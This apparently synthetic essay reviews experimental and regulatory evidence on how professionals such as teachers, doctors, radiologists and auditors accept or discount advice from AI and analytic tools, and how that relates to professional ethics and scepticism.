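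The strongest evidence that individuals matter is that some of them objected. Taylor did the same job as other compliance officers and recognised that the debts would be wrong, so it was possible to see the problem despite the way the department had organised the work. Her colleagues could have spoken up too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) does not suggest that better procedures can replace integrity, but it does recommend that managers consult frontline staff on new programmes and respond to their feedback. Taylor was able to recognise the mistake and willing to report it, but she had no authority to stop it. She told Campbell that she had only ever raised her concerns inside the department, and the scheme ran for almost three more years.

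## Do professionals pass on a tool's mistakes?

Colleen Taylor saw that averaging would produce false debts, but a single scandal cannot show how many people in her job would have seen it. Experiments give a better idea, because researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can count how many of those participants accept. Some experiments have found that professionals accept a tool's errors too readily, while others have found that they give its good advice too little weight.

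### A wrong mark from a machine or a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's answer in the teacher's own subject, a list showing which of its five parts were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four parts were right and the answer deserved 8; in the lenient version, only one was right and it deserved 2. Roughly half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an automated grading system had. All of them then gave their own mark.

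The study measured how far each teacher's mark was from the correct one. If the correct mark was 8, a teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 would be 3 points out. On average, teachers were 1.38 points out when the harsh mark came from a colleague and 1.58 when it came from the machine, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that the machine label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague figure (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Both differences estimate the same effect because teachers were randomly assigned to a label.

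For lenient marks, the label made no clear difference. Teachers were off by 1.93 points with a colleague's mark and 1.81 with the machine's. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out, on its own, an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, in a combined analysis, the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

Most of the error didn't depend on teachers believing that a machine had given the harsh mark. Those who believed a colleague had given it still ended up, on average, nearly halfway between the wrong mark and the right one. They may have treated any existing mark as a starting point, or they may have disagreed with the researchers about what the work deserved. The experiment had no group that marked the work without seeing a mark first, so it can't show how much of the error the suggested mark caused.

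The teachers deferred to AI despite distrusting it. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou said in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. This should worry employers who rely on staff scepticism as a safeguard.

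Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see strictness as a sign of competence, so they trust a strict machine more. Their statistical analysis attributes about 73% of the label's effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. However, the teachers rated the grader's ability after marking, and some may have been justifying the marks they had just given. They also rated the machine as less able than the colleague, even in the harsh version, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the machine because they thought it more able.

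The findings about particular groups of teachers are also uncertain. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh machine mark. The study found the clearest effect in those groups, but it urges caution about the differences because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

### Doctors who could have learned from their patients

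The teachers never found out whether their marks were right, but in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors feedback after every case. They recruited participants online who said they were practising doctors, and used the answers of 105 in a first experiment and 118 in a second. The doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

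The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the others. Asked afterwards to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer for both was 50.

At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. The label seems accurate because the doctors withhold a working drug from the patients who supposedly won't benefit. To discover the mistake, a doctor would have to compare only the patients who received the drug.

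In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still gave it to 78% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of the "low sensitivity" patients. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, but the correct answer was zero for both. The false pattern from the first experiment can't explain this, since both groups recovered equally often. The doctors also left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had many chances to notice that people got better without the drug.

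It was reasonable for the doctors to follow the label at first, because they had no other information about the patients. It is troubling that 60 results did so little to change their minds, but it isn't clear that AI was the cause. No group saw labels from a human expert, and the same researchers found much the same thing when they ran a similar task with members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based. The invented disease also made the doctors' medical knowledge useless, and in practice doctors would know more about each patient than the label.

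### How researchers measure deference

One way to measure deference is to count reversals, in which someone makes a correct judgment alone and then changes it after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports 38 reversals in 560 estimates. The 28 participants, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, first estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images without help. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

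An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. A sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative, which may lead to the wrong treatment. About 7% of the estimates made with AI were reversals, meaning that they moved from the right side of 25% to the wrong side after a wrong AI prediction.

That 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among its wrong predictions must be higher. But people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and nobody did the second round without AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

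Another measure is the *weight of advice*, which shows how far someone moves towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. Moving about halfway is sensible if the adviser is as good as you are and has reached its view independently. The weight measures how much people deferred, but whether they should have depends on how good the advice was.

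Time pressure raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 reversals in each condition, but the mistaken estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, by 28 percentage points on average compared with 19 without it. These averages come from very few cases. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

The AI still reduced the average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. A laboratory could reasonably adopt such a tool even knowing that it would sometimes lead a pathologist to abandon a correct answer.

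In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from three features of an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study counted reversals within a single sitting, which leaves less room for people to change their minds by chance.

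In the easier rounds, where participants could see all three features, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those rounds include ones where the advice was right. The researchers estimated that the chance of following wrong advice was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

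Skill may explain part of the difference. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, little better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this. The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues think that military training helps, but they did not test cadets before and after it. The cadets are also students who have not yet identified aircraft in combat.

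One result suggests the cadets used the advice sensibly. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had supposedly been extensively tested as when it was still being tested. Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. The public did not distinguish clearly between tested and untested sources.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading because the analysis seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the analysis.

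### Professionals who gave a tool too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence of underuse in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. For each condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

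The AI, an academic model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their own answers moved about 18% closer to those predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Having the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with AI when its prediction strongly indicated that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. AI also helped when radiologists had been unsure without it, and hurt when they had been confident without it that nothing was wrong.

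To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. Someone who combines the evidence perfectly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* being larger than *d*, and "automation neglect" as *b* being smaller. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it concerns only the relative weight a person gives to the AI, not whether the person checked anything.

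For example, a radiologist might read an X-ray and estimate a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a prediction that is four times as likely for patients with pneumonia as for patients without it. If this is entirely new evidence, the odds should become 4 to 4, or 50%. A radiologist who gives it half the proper weight (*b* = 0.5) will only double the odds to 2 to 4, or about 33%, which is too low but closer to the right answer than 20%.

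Now suppose the AI's prediction is based on the same faint shadow that made the radiologist say 20%. The prediction adds nothing, and the right answer is still 20%. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence and gives it half weight will again say 33%, and this time the AI has made the estimate worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and also did not allow for the fact that both were based on the same image. In the model, the first mistake alone can never make the radiologist's decisions worse than they would have been without AI, but the second can.

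Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason. Some of the radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference. They were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

Family doctors in Denmark also gave AI less weight than an equally accurate urine test. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 of them about patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The doctors gave a diagnosis and a treatment decision, then decided again after seeing either an AI prediction or the result of a dipstick urine test. They changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

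The doctors who did use the AI treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, which they were not. When they saw the AI's result alongside a second signal that added nothing new, they counted the same evidence twice, as the radiologists had. Overall, the AI signal led to more antibiotic prescriptions, so a tool can increase prescribing even when doctors distrust it.

### Why the results differ

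The experiments compared AI advice with different things, and participants had different ways of checking it.

| Participants | What the researchers compared | How participants could check the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Greek teachers | A machine's mark and the same mark from a colleague | Count the correct parts on a list of five |
| Doctors given patient labels | Patients with one AI label and patients with the other | Compare recoveries with and without the drug |
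| Pathology staff | Estimates with AI and their own earlier ones without it | Look at the image again |
| West Point cadets | Cadets and the public, and AI and human advice | Match the aircraft's features to a guide |
| Radiologists | Readings with and without AI | Read the X-ray, sometimes with clinical history |
| Danish family doctors | An AI prediction and an equally accurate dipstick | Consider the description of the patient |

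What counts as "too much" or "too little" reliance therefore depends on what a study compares the machine with. The Greek teachers deferred to a machine more than to a colleague whose mark was equally wrong, while the Danish doctors deferred to a machine less than to a test they had probably used for years. The same person could do both, because a colleague's opinion and a familiar test are not equally persuasive. Neither comparison shows what people would have decided without any advice, which a hospital or school needs to know before it buys a tool.

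People can also resist a tool's advice in general and still accept it in the wrong cases. The pathology staff seldom crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, but more than half of the changes they did make were mistakes. Raising or lowering their overall trust in the AI would not necessarily have helped, because they needed to know which of its predictions to trust. The radiologists had the same difficulty when the AI's predictions were uncertain.

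Whether the error is harsh or lenient may matter too. If the result for harsh marks also held in lending, a loan officer would be more likely to let an unfair refusal stand if a machine had made it, with no similar effect for over-generous approvals. Applicants would then bear most of the harm. This is only a possibility, because the teachers judged one fixed mark that was always 3 points out, and none of the other experiments compared harsh and lenient errors in this way.

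People don't always correct an error, even when checking for it is easy. The Greek teachers had a list that nearly gave them the answer, but many of them left some of the error in place. This suggests that saving effort doesn't fully explain automation bias. However, we can't tell from their marks whether they read the list, and participants in a short online survey may skim even a short list.

The doctors with the invented drug could have learned more from feedback than most professionals can, because they saw what happened to the patients they left untreated. A loan officer who declines an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. If the tool wrongly advises against lending to people with irregular incomes and the officer follows it, the bank will collect almost no evidence of the mistake, however long it keeps records.

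### When an uncorrected error is an ethical lapse

Participants in these studies were not asked whether they had met their own ethical standards, so we have to judge whether an error was also an ethical lapse by each professional's duties.

A teacher owes a pupil a mark based on the pupil's work. If the list shows four correct parts out of five and the teacher leaves the mark at 5 because a machine gave it, the pupil has not been properly assessed. This is a small lapse of care, because looking at the list would have taken seconds. It is also unfair if the teacher would have corrected the same mark from a colleague, since the pupil's result then depends on whether a colleague or a machine marked the work first.

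But a mark that differs from the list isn't always a lapse. Some teachers told Goulas and colleagues that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade. One wrote about a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if the school held the child back. A teacher who raises a mark for that reason has thought about what the pupil is owed, even if other teachers may think it wrong. In the experiment, the pupils were anonymous, so the teachers had no such reasons for leaving the harsh mark unchanged.

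Many of the pathologists' reversals are easier to excuse. Estimating the share of tumour cells by eye is hard, and experts often disagree. A pathologist who studies the image, considers advice from an AI that usually improves the estimate, and still ends up on the wrong side of the 25% cutoff has made an honest mistake. The same reversal would be a lapse if the pathologist had copied the AI's number without looking at the image.

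The doctors' duty to question the invented drug's label grew as the results came in. Nobody could blame them for following the label with the first few patients, but by the end they had enough evidence to question it. In the first experiment, the "low sensitivity" patients were missing out on a drug that worked. A real doctor has a duty to give some attention to whether a treatment is working, and to do so equally for both groups. The doctors' mistaken ratings of the drug suggest that they did not know they were falling short, which would make the lapse unintended.

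A family doctor who disregards an accurate prediction just because it comes from an AI is also at fault, for ignoring evidence that might help the patient. But a doctor who has seen hundreds of dipstick results has reason to trust them, and a survey cannot provide that experience with a new tool. Wanting to see how well the AI performs before trusting it is a defensible professional judgment.

The experiments are weak evidence about lapses that professionals only half notice. A teacher completing an anonymous survey gains at most a little time by leaving a harsh mark uncorrected. At work, a reviewer may have a target to meet, a client to keep or a manager who questions every override. Professionals who pass on errors without these pressures might pass on more under them, but these experiments can't show how many more.

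### Errors caught and missed in everyday work

These studies did not track ordinary work over months or years to record how many of a tool's errors professionals caught and how many they passed on. The experiments lasted from a few minutes to several sessions and used invented or old cases, and nobody's mark or treatment depended on the answers. Megalokonomou told Dolan that real grading is more complex and involves repeated use of AI over time.

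The rates could be higher or lower at work. Professionals may take more care when a real patient is waiting. But most of these experiments used advice that was wrong far more often than an employer would tolerate. Every mark the teachers saw was wrong, and the drug labels were made up. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen two hundred correct recommendations in a row may therefore be less likely than the participants in these studies to catch the next wrong one.

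The field evidence from lenders doesn't show how often officers accept a tool's mistakes, because it measured profit and credit risk. An override log doesn't show this either, because a file where the officer wrongly agreed with the tool looks the same as one where both were right. To count the accepted mistakes, someone would have to decide a random sample of finished files again, including those where the officer and the tool agreed, without seeing either answer.

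## Do auditors question what their analytical tools show?

Auditors ought to be better than most professionals at checking a tool's output, because doubting figures is their job. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor tells investors and lenders whether those accounts are free of serious misstatement. Auditing standards require professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. Richard Moriarty, who runs the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), calls scepticism part of the "stock in trade of an auditor" in City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*.

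Auditors' relationship with the client makes it difficult for them to question what their tools show. The company pays for the audit, and its managers usually have a say in who does the next one. The auditor doesn't know the investors who rely on the audit.

Audit tools also differ from those in the experiments with teachers and doctors because they often test the client's figures. An auditor who ignores a tool's warning is accepting those figures, so distrusting the tool can make the auditor less sceptical of the client.

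An auditor can sometimes ignore a warning without acting unethically. Some tests give so many false alarms that pursuing them all would be unreasonable, and the fault is then in the test. A useful check is whether the auditor could defend the reason for ignoring the warning to an investor who relied on the accounts.

### Why honest auditors may favour the client

In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article in the Harvard Business Review, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that most bad audits come from unconscious bias, not corruption. They blamed three features of audit work. Accounting rules leave room for interpretation, such as when a sale counts as revenue, and people tend to read unclear evidence in their own favour. Auditors have a business reason to keep the client happy. Auditors also endorse figures that someone else prepared, and people accept a biased judgment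 from someone else more readily than they would make one themselves.

Ordinary psychology makes the bias worse. Auditors know the client's staff but not the investors a bad audit might harm. An angry client is an immediate problem, while a lawsuit is distant and uncertain. An auditor who accepts a small irregularity one year has trouble rejecting a larger one the next, because doing so would expose the earlier mistake. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore thought that unconscious bias could turn into deliberate concealment at this point.

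Auditors can't correct a bias they don't notice, so the three expected threats of punishment to do little. They wanted to remove the incentives for bias, for example by barring audit firms from selling clients other services and by giving auditors fixed terms during which the client could not fire them.

The 2010 experiment supports this argument because accountants favoured whichever side they worked for, even when they had incentives to be objective. It is harder to say how biased real auditors become, since they have reputations to protect and regulators to face, and some may be partly aware of what they are doing.

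A data test might counteract the drift, because it shows the same fall in customer numbers whoever pays the auditor. But tools can also give auditors a new reason to please the client. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) describes guidance of 16 November 2026 for firms that share AI-derived insights with the companies they audit. If a firm shows a client what the firm's software has found, an outsider may think the firm is demonstrating the technology as a "basis for winning future work". Regularly offering insights on subjects unrelated to the audit may also make the auditor look too close to management. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) presents the guidance as a warning against overselling AI to win extra business. The guidance explains existing rules without adding new ones,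 and it is not evidence that auditors have acted on the incentive to please clients.

### A warning sign in someone else's test

Xiaoxing Li, Joseph Brazel, Anna Gold and Justin Leiby tested whether auditors act on a warning in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2023). They recruited 173 auditors from four firms in the Netherlands, with an average of 4.5 years' experience. Each participant estimated an imaginary client's sales from other data, then compared the estimate with the recorded amount. Most had done this kind of check in real audits.

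Most participants also had five charts. Four supported the client's reported sales growth. The fifth showed a sharp fall in non-financial measures, such as the numbers of customers and employees. Sales can grow while these shrink, but earlier research had found the same mismatch in companies that committed fraud. Participants read that their work was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was close.

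Every auditor who had charts saw the same five, but the charts came from different sources. Some auditors "developed" them in a limited sense: they wrote down what data they would use and where they would get it, read that they had spent many hours on the work, and made one of the four harmless charts. Others read that a teammate called Sam had made all the charts. A third group read this too, and also received a memo from Sam listing the hours spent choosing, collecting and checking the data. Li and colleagues asked some of the people with the memo to imagine being Sam, but this made no difference, so they combined the results. A final group had the same data without any charts.

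In the table, "acted on the warning" means that an auditor planned to test the non-financial figures, ask the client about them or tell the audit manager.

| How the auditors got the charts | Wanted more testing | Acted on the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Developed them | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited them | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited them with a memo | 34% | 47% |
| Had the data but no charts | No significant difference from 26% | 53% |

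Auditors who had worked on the charts were about twice as likely to want more testing as those who inherited them. With only 69 people in the comparison, the gap amounts to about ten auditors. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 6 to 50 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be small or very large.

Some auditors also wanted more testing without following up the warning. At least 17% of those who developed the charts wanted more testing but never mentioned the non-financial figures in their plans. On the stricter measure of following up the warning, the rates were 37% for auditors who developed the charts and 21% for those who inherited them, a difference that could more easily be due to chance. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, a press release from Brazel's university, describes the 54% as auditors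 who wanted more work and went to their boss or the client's management, but in the 2023 draft, no more than 37% raised the warning with either.

The memo's benefit also depends on the measure used. The share of auditors who wanted more testing rose from 26% to 34%, which was not a statistically significant increase, but the share who acted on the warning more than doubled, from 21% to 47%. Brazel recommends such memos as a cheap and practical step, and the second result gives that recommendation some support. An audit manager would still have to act on the information.

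Only 21% of auditors who inherited charts acted on the warning, compared with 53% of those who had just the data, even though firms use charts partly to make unusual patterns easier to see. Auditors who had developed the charts did save time, spending about nine minutes on the data compared with nearly thirteen for those without charts, and Li and colleagues judged these two groups about equally sceptical overall.

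### Why it matters who made the test

Li and colleagues think auditors who inherit a test lack psychological ownership, the feeling that something is theirs. People develop this feeling about things they control, know well or have put effort into, and it makes them feel responsible for what happens next. After the task, participants rated how much they felt they "owned" the charts, from 0 to 10. Those who had developed the charts gave an average rating of 4.74, compared with 3.63 among those who had inherited them. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, linked this difference in ownership to the difference in testing.

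This is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The researchers randomly assigned people to develop or inherit the charts, but they could not randomly assign the feeling of ownership. Some auditors may have felt more ownership because they had decided to do more testing. In the draft, the researchers also could not show that the memo worked through ownership. The memo clearly helped only participants who scored high on empathy, of whom 55% acted on the warning with a memo and 11% without one. Li and colleagues looked at empathy after the simpler explanation had failed, and splitting the sample left few people in each group. The published version, *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (2026), attributes the effects of both inheriting and the memo to ownership.

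Two other explanations fit the results less well. Auditors' confidence in the charts did not differ significantly between groups, so it is less likely that they trusted Sam's charts less than their own. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many auditors mentioned the warning when the researchers asked afterwards about anything inconsistent in the data, so it is less likely that they overlooked it.

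An auditor who sees a possible sign of fraud and drops it has failed in a professional duty. An investor would not accept the excuse that a colleague made the chart, since it shows the same thing whoever made it. The auditors may have been partly aware of their lapse, because some apparently saw the problem, and leaving it alone kept them closer to budget. However, they may have noticed the mismatch only when the researchers asked about it.

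Some auditors think of scepticism as part of a person's character. *Professional skepticism through audit praxis* draws on interviews with 21 highly experienced auditors and interprets scepticism as a virtue that people develop through practice. Someone with this virtue should question Sam's chart as readily as their own. Yet inheriting the charts reduced scepticism only among auditors with more experience of data visualisations. This subgroup was also small, but the result does not support the hope that familiarity with the tools will solve the problem.

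### When most warnings are false

Many warnings from data tools are false alarms. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, varied how often a tool gave false alarms and found that practising auditors were less sceptical when false alarms were more common. Consistently rewarding auditors for appropriate scepticism made them more sceptical, but not when false alarms were common.

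Many auditors cannot count on being rewarded for scepticism. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer, 2019) found that evaluators reward staff whose scepticism uncovers a misstatement but penalise staff who show appropriate scepticism and find none. The researchers tried to reduce this effect and failed.

Suppose a tool flags 100 transactions, five of which are wrong. A junior auditor who investigates them all will use up part of the budget on 95 that turn out to be fine. If the auditor's manager treats those 95 as wasted effort, the auditor is safer investigating fewer, even though this may mean missing some of the five errors.

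An auditor could reasonably tell an investor that only 5% of the warnings were genuine and that the team had checked a sample. The main problem is then a weak test. An auditor who ignored the warnings to avoid a poor appraisal would have a much worse excuse, and would probably know it, though the audit file might look the same. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues' results suggest that both reasons matter, because rewards made a difference but could not make up for a tool that was usually wrong.

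### A sophisticated tool and a partner's wishes

Auditors also want to please the partner in charge of the audit. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors assessed a client's valuation of one of its business units. If the unit was worth too little, the client would have to reduce its recorded goodwill, which is the amount a company pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the client's analysis, which made the unit look more valuable than it was.

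Participating auditors read that the partner thought previous audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough. They also read that their analytics tool, which was the same for everyone, was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors who had read that the tool was more sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence that favoured the client, but those who had read that it was less sophisticated did not. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description of the tool made no difference.

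The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing improves people's opinion of something unrelated. They also think having the better tool led auditors to expect more credit from the partner for a conclusion the client would like.

This result is closer to a loss of independence than anything in the experiment with inherited charts. The auditors' judgment moved towards what the partner wanted, even though the description of the tool contained no information about the value of the business unit. This resembles the bias that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described, except that the pressure came from the partner. The experiment can't show whether the auditors knew they were doing this. One of the researchers recruited them through a professional network, so they may not be typical.

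### Doubting a machine that contradicts the client

Audit firms often ask a valuation specialist to check a client's estimates, and some are building AI systems to do this work. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a case about a client's reserve, the money it sets aside to pay insurance claims. Evidence from the audit firm's own specialist suggested that the reserve was $28 million too low, a material amount for the audit. Some managers thought the specialist was a person, and others thought it was the firm's AI system. The specialist's memo explained the method and assumptions either briefly or much more thoroughly. The managers then proposed how large a correction the client should make.

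When managers received only a brief outline, they proposed smaller corrections if the evidence came from AI than if it came from a human specialist. An earlier experiment by Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla found the same preference for human specialists. When managers received a thorough explanation, they relied more on the AI and less on the human, and the difference disappeared. Commerford and Holman conclude that people judge evidence by its source when they don't have enough detail to judge the evidence itself.

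These managers may have done nothing wrong. An unfamiliar system that barely explains its method may deserve less trust than an experienced valuer, and an auditor could say so to an investor. The case also had no agreed right answer, so the smaller corrections after a detailed human memo might reflect either better scrutiny or too much sympathy for the client. But every doubt about the specialist led to a smaller correction, which favoured the client.

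Auditors sometimes have a worse reason to discount AI. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026), by Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, describes experiments in which highly experienced auditors ranked their own skills. They mostly put analytical thinking near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their weakest skill, and others about their strongest.

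They then assessed the discount rate a client had proposed for a fair value estimate. A discount rate converts future income into its value today, and small changes in the rate can change that value a lot. Income of £1 million a year for ever is worth £10 million at a rate of 10%, but £12.5 million at 8%. In every version of the case, a valuation specialist pointed out that the client's rate was aggressive. The versions differed only in how much the specialist had relied on AI.

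Auditors who had written about their weakest skill were more likely to discount the advice if it relied heavily on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent and were more willing to accept the client's figure. Those who had written about their strongest skill did not react this way. In a second experiment in *Study* (Moone, 2026), a neutral group wrote about their journey to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

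Peecher and colleagues conclude that the auditors were protecting their self-esteem. If they are right, this is a plausible example of an unintended ethical lapse. The auditors probably thought they were being careful about a new technology, but they let a doubtful figure through for a reason they would not accept in anyone else. The published summaries give no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much this matters in practice. All the advice in these experiments was also good, and an exercise that makes auditors more open to AI-based advice might make them more likely to accept bad advice too.

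### What firms and regulators have measured

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve tools for use in audits. All six had some process for testing whether a tool worked properly before releasing it, although some processes were less developed. Only two recorded the tool's limitations on the approval forms, while others left this to training and guidance. After release, the firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences.

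None of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. A firm could therefore know that its software plotted customer numbers correctly without knowing whether its auditors responded when the numbers fell. These findings rest largely on what the firms told the FRC in 2024. The firms also said they wanted to improve their monitoring.

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI that it described as the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). Agentic systems can carry out a series of steps by themselves. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists human review as one of four kinds of protection, along with system design, certification, and staff education and governance.

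Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026) reports that the FRC, in its guidance, warns auditors about misunderstanding AI output. The FRC also said the guidance was "not a response to identified quality deficiencies", which is only mildly reassuring if firms have not been measuring AI's effect on quality. About a week earlier, the FRC had announced that it would conduct fewer formal inspections and rely more on the firms' own quality systems.

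The 2026 inspections graded audits overall, so their results cannot show whether tools made auditors more or less sceptical. CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of the 116 audits the FRC inspected needed no more than limited improvements, the same proportion as the year before, with some weaknesses in areas that depend heavily on judgment. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) warns that better firm-wide systems do not always lead to consistently good audits. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, lists professional scepticism among the review's recurring concerns.

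There is some evidence that the tools help. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, by Holmstrom and Peters, cites a 2022 study in which Fedyk and colleagues found that investment in AI improved audit quality and reduced fees. Quality could improve even if individual auditors follow up fewer of the warnings they see, because the tools may find problems that people would have missed.

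### What is missing from real audits

For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, mostly partners and managers at large audit firms. The interviewees said AI tools are usually optional at their firms, although managers who don't use one may have to explain why. They also believed the tools leave auditors free to make their own judgments. But people are poor judges of how carefully they check, and half of the interviewees were partners, who may have reasons to defend their firm's investment in the tools.

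None of these studies measured how often auditors on real engagements follow up a tool's warnings, or how often dismissed warnings turned out to be right. Researchers would need to know what each tool flagged, who had built the test, what the auditor did next and whether the client later had to correct its accounts. Even then the answer would be incomplete, because some misstatements never come to light. Firms also don't choose at random which auditors use tests that someone else built. If most of those auditors are new staff, a difference in follow-up might reflect inexperience rather than a lack of ownership.

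The participants in the experiments also did not risk losing a client's fee by asking another question. That risk could make auditors much more willing to dismiss a warning from a test that someone else built.

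## Are people less honest when a machine carries out the decision?

The auditors in those experiments had to decide how to respond to a tool's output, but professionals also give tools instructions. A credit manager chooses what a lending model is set to optimize, and an auditor might ask a language model to draft the case for a client's valuation. If people ask machines to do things they would not do themselves, tools could lead to more lapses in this way too. Most of the evidence comes from games that online volunteers and students play for small sums.

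### Rolling a die and reporting the result

In the die-roll task, participants roll a die in private and report the number, earning more money for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports from a large group average about 3.5, so the amount by which the average exceeds 3.5 shows how much the group cheated. Earlier studies found that cheating on the task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

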